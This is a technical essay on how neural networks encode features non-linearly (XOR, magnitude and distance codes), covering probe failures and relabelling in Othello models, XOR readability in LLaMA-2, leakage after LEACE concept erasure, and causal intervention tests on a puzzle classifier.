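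Multiplication isolates the part of the signal that reverses between the two slices. If δ₊ and δ₋ are the differences between the class means in each slice, the reversing part is (δ₊ − δ₋)/2 and the common part is (δ₊ + δ₋)/2. An XOR code has only the reversing part. If a feature has a large common part, its class means differ in the same direction in both slices. If its overall class means still coincide, the feature must be correlated with g in a way that cancels the difference.

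The slice test can also mislead, because the researcher supplies the second feature instead of reading it from the activations. He et al. give an extreme example in which W and Z are independent fair coin flips and the activation contains only W XOR Z. The activation has the same distribution whatever Z is, so no decoder could recover Z from it alone, but anyone who also knows W can recover Z perfectly. Before calling something an XOR code, one should therefore check that the second feature can be decoded from the same activations.

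### Black and white, mine and theirs

The Othello network is the best-known case in which changing the labels changed the conclusion. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained this small GPT-style model without showing it a board. They then trained probes on its activations to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe had an error rate of 20.4% and the best two-layer probe 1.7%, so they concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

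The linear probes had learned very little about colour, even less than their error rate suggests. About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would have an error rate of 23.5%.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same model for "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) and "yours" instead of black and white.

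| Probe and label | Best accuracy over layers |
|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black or white | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine or yours | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures, with at most 75.8% for black/white labels and 99.5% for mine/yours labels. The relabelled probe worked even on a model with one layer.

This amounts to the slice test. "Mine" means black at odd-numbered moves and white at even-numbered moves. A black-or-white probe trained only on odd moves would therefore be the mine-or-yours probe, and one trained only on even moves would be the same probe with its sign reversed. The success of the non-linear probe shows that the activations contain both ownership and turn, which together determine colour. But the model doesn't appear to store colour along its own direction, since a linear probe for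 colour stays near 75% accuracy at every layer after the first.

Chess models behave similarly. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that linear probes on these models had worked for the labels "mine" and "yours" but not for "white" and "black". Researchers usually read the activations at each full stop in the game notation, where it is always white's turn. The two labellings coincide at those positions, so the researchers were already working within a single slice.

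Nanda and colleagues edited the activations to test whether the model itself uses "mine", since a better probe score alone doesn't show that. They added the "mine" or "yours" vector for one square at every layer and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of wrong moves fell from 2.72 without editing to 0.10. Li and colleagues' more elaborate method, which follows the gradient of a non-linear probe, averaged 0.12. A fixed "black" vector could not work here, because the direction needed reverses with each move.

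*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for a second linear copy of the board. After the two directions that a 99.4%-accurate probe used for each square were projected out, a retrained probe reached only 33% accuracy, which is chance if the three states are weighted equally. This makes another linear copy at that layer unlikely, though a non-linear one could remain.

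Pranjal Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe's score should be compared with a floor, the score that simple properties of the input already give. For Othello, a natural floor is the score given by the discs' original placement, before any flips. A linear black-or-white readout does no better than that floor, while a mine-or-yours readout recovers most of what the flips add. Relative to this floor, the gap between the two readouts is wider than their raw accuracies of 75% and 99% suggest.

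Nanda and colleagues don't claim that there is always a right label. Their example is a network that computes gravity and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the second is at least as natural because gravitational force depends on squared distance. In Othello, the editing experiment gives a reason to prefer one description, which a probe score alone would not have given.

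### Does LLaMA store XORs that it has no use for?

One researcher suggested that when a language model represents two features linearly, it tends to represent their XOR linearly too, even with no obvious reason to. Sam Marks, who had written *The Geometry of Truth* with Max Tegmark, thought this absurd and set out to refute it in January 2024, but the claim held in every case he tested.

Marks used about 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and about 1,500 negated ones, with true and false examples of each. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. This gave three yes-or-no features: whether the speaker is Alice, whether the statement contains "not", and whether it is true. He trained logistic regressions on 80% of the data, using LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations on the final full stop.

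For XORs of these features, accuracy on the remaining 20% was perfect or nearly perfect. The baseline is 75%, not 50%, because a linear probe for "Alice or not" already reaches 75%, as in layout C.

Truth XOR "not" is a less surprising pair than "Alice" XOR "not". It indicates whether the city really is in the named country, which a model might well compute as a step in judging the negated sentence. "Alice" XOR "not" has no such use, and Marks chose it for that reason. Other versions put the name at the end, or followed random text with "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", and gave the same result.

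He also centred the plain and the negated statements separately, by subtracting each set's mean. This removes the mean code for "not", so a linear probe can no longer read that feature. Probes for "Alice" XOR "not" and for truth XOR "not" still worked.

The four group means explain why. Write μ with one sign for Alice or Bob and another for "not" or plain. If the groups are equally common, the difference between the two XOR class means is

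½[(μ₊₋ + μ₋₊) − (μ₊₊ + μ₋₋)].

It is zero exactly when the four means form a parallelogram, which happens when "Alice" adds the same vector to plain and to negated statements. Subtracting a separate mean from each set shifts that set's two corners by the same vector. This can't turn another shape into a parallelogram, so centring doesn't remove a stored XOR.

This also suggests that the result could arise because "Alice" adds a slightly different vector when "not" is present, without the network computing an XOR and setting aside a direction for it. One reply to Marks proposed that this happens because attention heads carry both features, and carry each a little less well when both are active. Even a small difference can be enough. If it separates the XOR class means by 0.2 along a direction where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, a linear probe gets about 98% right. LLaMA-2-13B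 has 5,120 dimensions in which such a direction could occur.

The principal components fit this reading. "Not" was visible along the first component and "Alice" along the third, but their XOR did not appear until about the sixth, so it accounted for much less of the variation.

### Controls, objections and failed replications

Marks repeated the test on a copy of the model in which he had shuffled the entries of every weight matrix. This destroys what the model learned but keeps the overall statistics of the weights. Linear probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but a probe for their XOR didn't exceed 75% accuracy. Marks concluded that the XOR is not just a by-product of passing features through many random non-linear layers.

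Some probes on the shuffled model scored below 50%, which made readers suspicious. The likely cause is the artefact described earlier, which comes from splitting a balanced pool. For example, if exactly half of the statements about India are true, a surplus of true statements in the training set leaves a surplus of false ones in the test set. A rerun with 10,000 inputs of a different kind was meant to rule this out.

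A more serious weakness of the control is that a shuffled model may fail because it has lost the redundant copies of features that trained transformers often carry. One respondent passed vectors of +1s and −1s through small random networks and found that the XOR became linearly readable if the input contained many copies of each feature, but not if it contained only one. If lost redundancy explains the shuffled model's failure, that failure is little evidence that the trained model learned to compute XORs rather than producing them as a by-product.

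Attempts to find the effect elsewhere had mixed results. One person tested an unnamed internal model on 100,000 Amazon reviews, each with "Alice" or "Bob" in front. Probes for the name and for the sentiment were more than 90% accurate, but probes for their XOR never exceeded the 75% baseline. Another group tested Pythia-70m and beat 75% only in the last layer at one training checkpoint. Neither test was a careful replication, and the person who ran the first warned that their confidence was low. Still, the results suggest that the effect depends on the model and the features.

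The claim can't be true of all features. If the model stored the XOR of every pair of features, and each XOR counted as a feature, it would also need to store XORs of three, four and more features. A respondent used a theorem by Jürgen Forster to show that making all of these linearly readable for n independent features takes roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions. By that bound, 5,120 dimensions are enough for at most 24 features.

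Marks worried mainly about probes that must work on new data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for truth using only statements by Alice. On those statements, truth and truth XOR "Alice" are indistinguishable, so the probe will use both directions. On Bob's statements, the XOR direction's relation to truth reverses. If the plain feature has strength s and the XOR has strength t, the probe separates the classes by an amount proportional to s² + t² on Alice's statements and s² − t² on Bob's. When s and t are equal, the probe drops to chance on Bob's statements. When t is half of s, the separation shrinks by 40% but the classes stay in the right order.

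A truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on plain statements worked less well on negated ones. We would expect this if truth interacts strongly with negation and only slightly with the speaker's name.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) describes how XOR can become available in a toy network trained only to compute AND. The network had 100 yes-or-no inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 ReLU neurons, and was trained to output the AND of every pair of inputs. After training, each neuron mixed all the inputs, with one of two weights per input. For any two inputs, this makes four types of neuron, which respond differently to the four combinations of input values. A weighted sum of the four types can approximate any Boolean function of the two inputs, including XOR.

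By Newgas's figures, the weights for reading the XOR are about 2.4 times as large overall as those for reading one input. Logistic regression usually penalises large weights, so it would tend to favour the plain feature, which would explain why probes often generalise despite the stored XORs. Freezing the first layer at random values gave a similar pattern of readout weights. This is further reason to doubt that a readable XOR shows that the network learned to compute it, although a network with 100 independent inputs is very different from LLaMA.

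### Equal means overall, different means within groups

In an XOR code, the class differences in the two slices cancel, so the class means coincide. Class means can also coincide when the differences point the same way in both slices. He et al. study this case in images from which someone has tried to erase a sensitive attribute.

Suppose that chest X-rays have a score with the following values, and that the numbers in brackets are the numbers of images.

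| | No chest tube | Chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung | 0 (3 images) | −1 (1 image) |
| Collapsed lung | 2 (1 image) | 1 (3 images) |

The average score is 0.5 both with and without a tube, so the centroid test detects nothing. But within each diagnosis, a tube lowers the score by 1. A collapsed lung raises the score, and patients with a collapsed lung are more likely to have a tube, so the two effects cancel overall. The slice test detects the tube in both diagnoses. Multiplying by the sign of the diagnosis does not, because the tube's effect has the same direction in both, which distinguishes this arrangement from an XOR code. A linear probe also reads the tube perfectly if it receives the diagnosis as an extra input.

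Both kinds of cancellation follow from one identity. Let q be the share of images with the diagnosis, c₁ and c₀ the covariances between activation and attribute within the two diagnosis groups, μ₁ and μ₀ the mean activations of those groups, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ the shares with a tube. The overall covariance between activation and attribute is

q c₁ + (1 − q) c₀ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

LEACE makes this sum zero. In an XOR code the first two terms cancel each other, but in the X-ray example they point the same way and the last term cancels them. If the diagnosis is correlated with the attribute and a linear probe can still read the diagnosis from the class means, the last term isn't zero, so at least one of the first two is also nonzero. Erasing the attribute from the overall means then leaves it in the means of at least one group. He and colleagues call information that remains within groups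 "conditional leakage".

The test used 19,237 chest X-rays and activations from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on such X-rays. About 39% of patients with a collapsed lung had a chest tube, compared with 1% of the others. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, the activations still contained information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, since an attacker reached 0.771 within diagnosis groups, compared with 0.870 before erasure. The best attacker without the diagnosis reached 0.804 after LEACE, so comparing that score with 0.886 could hide the remaining information.

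Logistic regression, which had to use one direction for both groups, reached only 0.606, so much of that 0.771 does not come from class means. Some of the 0.606 could come from fitting the eraser on different patients. When He and colleagues fitted it on the same images that the attacker saw, logistic regression scored 0.564 in one group and 0.530 in the other. A version of LEACE that equalises the means within each group lowered these scores to 0.502 and 0.483. The difference between group means is therefore real but modest. The experiment does not show whether the non-linear attacker used a reversal between groups, a difference in spread or something else.

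The version of LEACE that works within groups also did less damage. It lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs by 0.042, compared with 0.176 for ordinary LEACE, with about the same leakage to the strongest attacker.

A second experiment tested four image models on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. AUROCs within groups were far higher there, at 0.860 to 0.900 after LEACE, but almost entirely because of non-linear information, which equal means don't rule out. Non-linear attackers that weren't given the second attribute did equally well, at 0.863 to 0.903. Most of the pairs were only weakly correlated, so the overall means hid little.

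## One hidden feature described in three ways

In 2026, BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, about a small neural network built to contain one non-linear feature. BlueDot asked the public to find the feature, explain how the network represents it, and train a network with an even stranger representation. About 150 people sent in correct answers. The network is the text classifier behind the "country" example in earlier sections.

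A pretrained sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns each text into 384 numbers. A five-layer network with ReLUs then predicts eight yes-or-no features: number, question, colour, food, sentiment, country, person and body part. It is more than 95% accurate on each. The puzzle is about a layer of 64 neurons. After the ReLU, its activations encode seven of the features linearly and "country" in some other way.

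Published solutions identify the same feature but describe its encoding in different ways. One describes it as magnitude along the axis that also encodes food. Another describes it as an XOR with food. A third describes it as distance from the centre of a plane in which the angle encodes food and sentiment.

### From a failed linear probe to one axis

The food-axis solver started with cheap tests and moved on to more elaborate ones.

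| Test for "country" | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | AUROC 0.487 |
| Small non-linear network as a probe | AUROC 0.987 |
| XOR, AND and OR of other pairs of features | best match 51.2% |
| Nearest class mean | accuracy 49.5% |
| Length of the activation, shorter meaning "country" | AUROC 0.79 |
| Quadratic probe on eight principal components | AUROC 0.973 |
| Squared projection onto that probe's main axis | AUROC 0.944 |
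| Squared projection onto the food axis | AUROC 0.976 |

The linear probe had an AUROC of at least 0.995 for each of the other seven features, so the failure is specific to "country". Linear probes also failed for the plane solver and the XOR team, with accuracies of 44.5% and 43%. As explained earlier, splitting a pool of examples with matched class means can push accuracy below 50%, so these scores are not good evidence of a linear code with the sign reversed.

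The Boolean checks applied three operations to each of the 21 pairs of the other seven features, for a total of 63 checks. The solver's table of food and country labels contains 1,500 texts, so a match rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and 51.2% is no better than chance. The lowest match for an XOR was 49.0%, which also rules out the opposite of an XOR, "both or neither". But the checks cannot rule out an XOR of food with some unlabeled quantity.

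The solver concluded from the nearest-mean result that the country texts have no single common centre. That doesn't follow, since layout D gives the same result with all of class 1 at a single point. The solver's own scatter plot showed the country texts gathered near the centre and the other texts farther out.

The small non-linear network had already shown that the layer contains the feature, but the quadratic probe was the first test of a particular geometry to recover most of the signal. The eigenvalues of its matrix A were −8.47, −2.58, five smaller negative values and +0.70. A negative eigenvalue means that a large projection onto that axis, in either direction, counts against "country". The relative sizes of the eigenvalues are harder to interpret because they depend on the scale of the activations along each axis. If activations spread ten times as far along one axis as another, a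 weight a hundred times smaller has the same effect on the score. The better evidence for a single important axis is that the main axis alone had an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.973 for the full probe.

The solver then compared this axis with the linear probes for the other features. The axis had a cosine of 0.874 with the food probe (an angle of about 29 degrees), while its cosines with the other probes ranged from −0.30 to +0.38. The food axis gave the best single-axis score, 0.976. Correlated labels cannot explain the overlap, because each of the four combinations of food and country occurs in 365 to 386 of the 1,500 texts.

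The solver's conclusion that all the information about "country" lies on the food axis is slightly too strong. The non-linear probe had an AUROC of 0.987, and a quadratic probe on about 12 components had 0.99. Using more than one axis therefore removes roughly half of the remaining ranking errors.

### The same points in coordinates

The plane solver looked for the smallest space that still contains the feature. Each probe reduced the 64 activations to k numbers through a learned projection, then classified them with a small non-linear network. With k = 2 the accuracy was 97.3%, about the same as the 96.7% of a probe that used all 64 neurons. With k = 1 it was 94.7%, so the second axis removed about half of the errors, as in the food-axis solver's tests.

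In the resulting plane, the country texts form four small groups around the centre, and the other texts lie farther out. The plane solver also trained probes on each text's direction from the centre, ignoring its distance. These probes predicted food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but country with only 46.3%.

Eight points can show a simplified version of this arrangement. The sign of x encodes food, the sign of y encodes sentiment, and distance from the centre encodes "country".

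| Food | Positive sentiment | Country | No country |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| yes | no | (1, −1) | (3, −3) |
| no | yes | (−1, 1) | (−3, 3) |
| no | no | (−1, −1) | (−3, −3) |

Every description of the code corresponds to a quantity that separates the two classes perfectly.

| Description | Quantity | Country | No country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude on the food axis | x² | 1 | 9 |
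| XOR with food | x, with its sign reversed if there is no food | 1 | 3 |
| Distance in the plane | x² + y² | 2 | 18 |

The XOR team used a method close to the one in the middle row. They took the direction that separates country texts from the others when food is held fixed, projected the activations onto it, and multiplied the result by the sign for food. A linear probe's accuracy then rose from 43% to 93%. But in the eight-point example, as in layout B, this step produces the absolute value of x, so the "product with food" and the "magnitude on the food axis" are the same number.

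An XOR code in the sense of layout C would also need a yes-or-no quantity a that a linear probe can read, such that "country" is food XOR a. We can work out what a would have to be at each position on the food axis.

| x | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Country | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a = country XOR food | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The values of a alternate along the axis, so the best threshold classifies only 75% of the points correctly, and adding the y coordinate does not improve this. The eight points therefore do not contain two linearly readable variables whose XOR is "country". They still pass the slice test because they contain a code whose direction reverses with food.

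### Which tests favour which description

The three descriptions agree on the eight points but lead to different predictions about other tests and about points in between. For example, the point (1, 4) counts as "country" if only the food axis matters, because its x is small, but as "no country" if distance in the plane matters, because its squared distance from the centre is 17.

| Test | Magnitude on the food axis | XOR code as in layout C | Distance in a plane |
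|---|---|---|---|
| Large eigenvalues of the quadratic probe | one | two with opposite signs | two with the same sign |
| Region where the network answers "country" | a band | two opposite quadrants | an ellipse |
| Effect of moving a text away from the centre | can flip the answer | none | can flip the answer |
| Linear probe for "country XOR food" | 75% at best | 100% | 75% at best |

The two eigenvalues largest in magnitude, −8.47 and −2.58, have the same sign, which is evidence against an XOR code. They are compatible with encoding by class means or by magnitude, depending on how much weight one gives to −2.58.

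The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which the plane solver placed activations at positions all over the plane, kept their other 62 dimensions fixed, and recorded the network's predictions. The network predicted "country" inside an ellipse around the centre. If it used only the food axis, the region would be a band open at the top and bottom, and if it used an XOR code, the region would be two opposite quadrants.

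Distance in a plane is therefore the best of the three descriptions, if the axes can be weighted differently. The food-axis description approximates it well, and more closely the more stretched the ellipse is. It also works well because the outer texts are unevenly spread. If they filled a ring evenly, as in layout D, no single axis would fully separate the classes. In the eight-point example, the outer groups lie on the diagonals, so each axis separates them from the inner groups.

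The XOR description correctly describes the slices, because the country texts lie to the left of the others when food is present and to their right when it is absent. But as a claim about the code, it suggests that the network stores a second component, and the tests give no evidence of one. The last row of the table gives an easy way to look for it, using only a new set of labels and an ordinary linear probe.

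### Moving texts towards and away from the centre

A probe may be able to read the distance even if the network doesn't use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends testing whether the network uses such information by removing or changing it and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

As in layout B, adding a fixed vector would change the class of only some texts, so the edit has to depend on where each activation starts. Let c be the centre and let the columns of U be two perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the plane. The position in the plane is p = Uᵀ(x − c), and the edited activation is

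x′ = x + (k − 1)Up.

This multiplies the distance from the centre by k, while the angle and the other 62 dimensions stay the same. With k = 3, it moves (1, 1) to (3, 3) and (−1, −1) to (−3, −3).

The plane solver made such edits and ran the rest of the network on the results. Moving country texts outwards flipped the "country" prediction in 99.2% of cases, and moving other texts inwards flipped it in 82.1%. The predictions for the other seven features changed in only 0.6–1.2% of cases.

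*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that an intervention should be complete (fully change the targeted property) and selective (leave unrelated information alone). The distance edits are highly selective. The outward edits are also nearly complete, but the inward edits leave almost a fifth of the predictions unchanged.

One possible reason is that the probe's plane differs slightly from the one the network uses. To find the network's plane, the solver computed the gradient of the "country" output with respect to the 64 activations. For each text, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would alter the output fastest, and computing it requires no labels or second probe. Across texts, 97.3% of the variation in these gradients lay in two dimensions. This fits a network that uses distance from a centre in a plane, because the direction to the centre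 depends on the starting point.

The probe's plane and the gradient plane had an overlap of 0.757, where identical planes score 1 and random planes score about 0.18. The solver called this strong alignment. The chance value matches √(2/64), the root-mean-square cosine between two random planes in 64 dimensions. If overlap was measured this way, 0.757 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, and moving within the probe's plane would change only part of the position that the network uses.

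This figure may understate the true agreement. After the ReLU, 53 of the 64 neurons are zero for nearly every text. These neurons vary too little for a probe to learn from them, but the gradient can still point along them because it measures how the output would change if they became active. Comparing the planes using only the 11 active neurons would avoid this problem, but would raise the chance value to about 0.43.

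### Why the average is not a neutral value

The solver also tested whether the network needs the plane. Replacing every text's position in the plane with the average position reduced accuracy on "country" to 50.1%, while accuracy on the other features fell by at most about two percentage points. The solver concluded that no usable copy of "country" remained outside the plane.

The result shows that the network depends heavily on the plane, but it is weaker evidence that there is no other copy. The average in this code lies near the centre, where the country texts are. In the eight-point example it is exactly (0, 0). Moving every text there in effect gives the network the signal for "country" each time. If the network then answers "country" for every text, its accuracy will be about 50%, because half of the texts mention one. In a mean code with balanced classes, the average would lie halfway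 between the classes and would not signal either one.

A second copy could go unnoticed under these conditions. Suppose a network's score for "country" is

10 − r² + 5b,

where r is the distance from the centre and b is a separate copy of the feature, +1 for country texts and −1 for the others. With r set to 0, country texts score 15 and the others score 5. Both scores are positive, so the network always answers "country" and is right half the time. Yet the scores still separate the classes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Reporting the AUROC of the network's output after the edit, as well as its accuracy, would reveal such a copy.

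Averaging the position in the plane also erases the angle, which predicts both food and sentiment with about 98% accuracy. Yet the network's accuracy on food and sentiment hardly fell after this edit, so it must be able to read both from other dimensions.

This makes it less certain that the network reuses its food axis to store "country", as the food-axis solver proposed. A direction can predict food well without being the one the network uses for its own food prediction. *Decodability is Not Causality* examines a similar gap in sparse autoencoders. It takes a probe direction that affects behaviour and tests whether the dictionary entries most closely aligned with it are the ones that carry the effect. The corresponding test for the puzzle would be to change only the projection onto the food axis and see which predictions change.

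### Swapping a single coordinate

The XOR team used distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction by trying out edits, to test whether the network uses the feature. The method takes pairs of inputs that should get different answers, such as one text that mentions a country and one that does not. It replaces the coordinate of the first text's activation along some direction with the second's, and adjusts the direction until the network gives the second text's answer. The team found a single coordinate whose replacement flipped the network's output, and took this as proof that the geometry is causal.

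Suppose this coordinate is x in the eight-point example. Replacing the 1 in (1, 1) with a 3 gives (3, 1), whose squared distance from the centre is 10, halfway between the values for country texts (2) and the others (18). If the network gave both axes equal weight, it could give either answer. If the answer reliably flipped, that would suggest that x has more weight than y, as it does if the ellipse is narrow along the food axis.

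But a successful swap does not prove that the network normally uses the coordinate, because an edit can have the expected effect by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing behaviour through a subspace can create the illusion of having found the features behind that behaviour.

Three neurons are enough to produce the illusion. Suppose a feature is either +1 or −1, and the neurons' activations are (1, 0, 1) when it is +1 and (−1, 0, −1) when it is −1. The output is twice the second neuron's activation plus the third's. The second neuron is normally 0, so the output depends only on the third. The first neuron varies with the feature but doesn't affect the output.

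Swapping the coordinate along the direction (1, 1, 0), which leaves out the third neuron, turns the activation (1, 0, 1) into (0, −1, 1). The output changes from +1 to −2 + 1 = −1, which is the output for the other value of the feature. The swap succeeds because it also changes the second neuron, which affects the output but otherwise never varies. The first neuron does vary, but it has no effect on the output.

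Erasing the direction would not expose the problem either. Removing the component of (1, 0, 1) along (1, 1, 0) leaves (½, −½, 1), which gives an output of 0. The network would appear to need this direction to compute its answer and to be sensitive to changes along it, even though its normal computation uses neither of the neurons involved.

This kind of error is easy to make in the puzzle's layer, because 53 of its 64 neurons are nearly always at zero. A search over all 64 could find a direction that works by switching some of those 53 on, or by giving them negative values, which are impossible after a ReLU. Restricting the search to the 11 active neurons would remove most of this risk, and checking whether the edited activations resemble those from real texts would also help. The plane solver's edits are somewhat stronger evidence because they moved texts between regions of the plane that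 real texts occupy, although the combination with the other 62 dimensions may still have been unusual.

### A readable code that the network ignored

One entrant in the challenge to train a different network found a case with a complete mismatch between what could be decoded and what the network used. The entrant reserved three of the layer's 64 neurons for a position on a spherical shell. Training placed country texts on an inner shell and other texts on an outer one, with both groups spread in all directions from the centre. This is layout D in three dimensions, with a second shell in place of the central point.

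A fixed rule that compared each text's distance from the centre with the two target distances detected "country" almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998. The entrant then replaced the three neurons' values with points from the inner or outer shell, leaving the other 61 neurons unchanged. The average "country" logit, the network's log-odds that a text mentions a country, differed by only 0.0188 between the two edits. That difference would move a probability of 50% to about 50.5%.

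The network could work without the shells because the other 61 neurons also encoded "country", and a probe could read it from them with an AUROC of 0.9998. Training rewarded the network for writing the feature onto the shells, but not for reading it from them in later layers. A helix-shaped code in the same three neurons gave a similar result, with an AUROC of 0.9996 and a logit difference of 0.0389.

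The entrant continued training the network with changes that included a direct reward for responding to edits of the three neurons. The AUROC of the spherical code stayed almost the same, at 0.9997, but the effect of the edits rose to 3.50, enough to move a probability of 50% to about 97%. Setting the three neurons to zero now reduced the AUROC of the network's own "country" output to 0.53. Measuring only how well the code could be decoded would not have distinguished the network that relied on it from the one that ignored it.

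| | Before the further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the spherical code | 0.9998 | 0.9997 |
| Change in the "country" logit from edits | 0.0188 | 3.50 |

The entrant had designed this code, but unused information also occurs in networks that nobody has trained to contain it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, on an object-counting task. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations for patches that contained objects, but replacing those activations with ones from another image no longer affected the network's answer.

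*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites a similar finding in human vision. Researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of those areas predicted how people categorised it. A probe may also detect a different property that correlates with the label. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. They do not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

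The counting networks also showed the opposite pattern in their middle layers, where patching the activations for object patches flipped the networks' answers even though probes could recover little about the count from them. These activations may have carried intermediate signals that later layers used to work out the count. An edit that changes the answer therefore shows that something in the edited activations matters, but identifying it takes a probe or a more specific edit.

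## How a layer turns one code into another

The last layer of a classifier is a linear probe, since it converts a weighted sum of activations into a probability. By the LEACE theorem, it can beat a constant guess on cross-entropy only if the class means differ in the layer before it. A network that holds a feature only as a magnitude or XOR code in a middle layer must therefore turn it into a mean code before the last layer can use it.

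### What a linear map can and cannot change

A typical layer computes pre-activations Wx + b from the previous layer's activations x, then passes each one through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The linear step Wx + b transforms means and covariances separately, so two classes with equal means still have equal means afterwards. It can remove a difference in means if the difference lies in a direction that W maps to zero.

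A linear map can, however, move a difference in covariance from pairs of neurons to single neurons, as turning the axes of layout C did earlier. A neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ is always 0 in class 1 and either +2 or −2 in class 0, so the XOR code becomes a magnitude code on that neuron.

### What a ReLU does to a difference in spread

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The ReLU sets half of the values to zero, and the other half average σ√(2/π), so the mean output is

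½ × σ√(2/π) = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ.

Two classes with standard deviations of 1 and 3 had equal means before the ReLU. Afterwards their means are about 0.40 and 1.20.

This mean code is hard to read from a single neuron (AUROC 0.57) because half of each class is now at exactly zero. A second neuron with the opposite weights keeps the half that the first discards, and the two outputs add up to the absolute value, as the table shows for layout B.

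| Class | x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | +3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A linear probe on the two outputs, with equal weights and a threshold of 2, classifies every point correctly. For the Gaussian classes, the sum of the outputs, |x|, raises the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.80. The square gives the same AUROC because x² and |x| rank the examples in the same order. Layout C needs only one more step, in which the linear map computes x₁ + x₂ before the ReLUs are applied. The two ReLU outputs then add up to 2 for class 0 and 0 for class 1.

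The exchange works only if activations fall on both sides of the ReLU's threshold. For a Gaussian pre-activation with mean μ, the mean output is

σφ(μ/σ) + μΦ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. If both classes are centred on 10, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, their mean outputs differ by less than 0.001, because the ReLU passes nearly every value through unchanged. If both are centred far below zero, nearly every output is zero and the difference is lost.

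ReLUs can also turn mean codes into a magnitude code. Let f be +1 for texts that mention food and −1 for others, and let c be the same for countries. Then

2f − 1 + ReLU(f − c) + ReLU(c − f)

is +1 or −1 when a country is present and +3 or −3 when it is absent, and its sign gives the food label. This is layout B, built from two features that a linear probe could read one layer earlier. It resembles the puzzle's code, although the puzzle network may have produced that code in some other way.

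### Mean coding and covariance coding

Fischer and colleagues developed a general theory of this exchange using cumulants, a series of statistics that describe a distribution. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the covariance. The third and higher cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. A linear map transforms each cumulant separately, while a non-linearity mixes them.

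The mixing is easiest to see with the activation function z + αz², which they use in many of their experiments. If z has mean μ and variance σ², the mean output is

μ + αμ² + ασ²,

whatever the shape of the distribution. The variance of the output also depends on the mean. For a Gaussian it is (1 + 2αμ)²σ² + 2α²σ⁴. With α = 0.5, two classes that both have variance 1 but have means of 0 and 1 end up with variances of 1.5 and 4.5. A difference in means has thus produced a difference in spread.

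Fischer and colleagues call it mean coding when the classes differ only in their means, and covariance coding when they differ only in their covariances. Magnitude codes and XOR codes are both covariance coding if the classes' higher cumulants match.

Their first task shows that the same data can fit either description. It is a noisy version of layout C, with round clusters at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) for one class and at (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) for the other. Both classes have their mean at the origin, but the covariance between the two coordinates is +0.25 in one class and −0.25 in the other. The same data can also be described as four clusters with different means and the same covariance.

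They trained small networks on these summaries alone, using formulas to carry the means and covariances through the layers. After 2,000 steps, they continued training on another description of the data. Every network had reached at least 91% accuracy before the switch, where the best possible was 97.5%.

| Switch | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|
| From covariances to cluster means | changed about as fast as at the start of training |
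| From covariances to individual examples | a modest jump |
| From cluster means to individual examples | no jump |

The two descriptions therefore lead to different solutions, and a network trained on ordinary examples tends to end up near the one based on cluster means. So even if a covariance spectrum shows that two classes with equal means differ in covariance, the network may still be handling each cluster separately.

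### How much means and covariances explain

A pre-activation in a wide layer is a sum of many small contributions, so its distribution tends towards a Gaussian by the central limit theorem. In a layer that receives input from N neurons, the cumulant of order n scales as N^(1 − n/2). With 100 neurons, the third-order cumulant shrinks by a factor of about 10 and the fourth-order cumulant by about 100. Fischer and colleagues show that this can also hold in trained networks, if individual weights are small enough and different neurons respond to nearly unrelated parts of the previous layer's variation. The first layer is an exception when the input has few dimensions.

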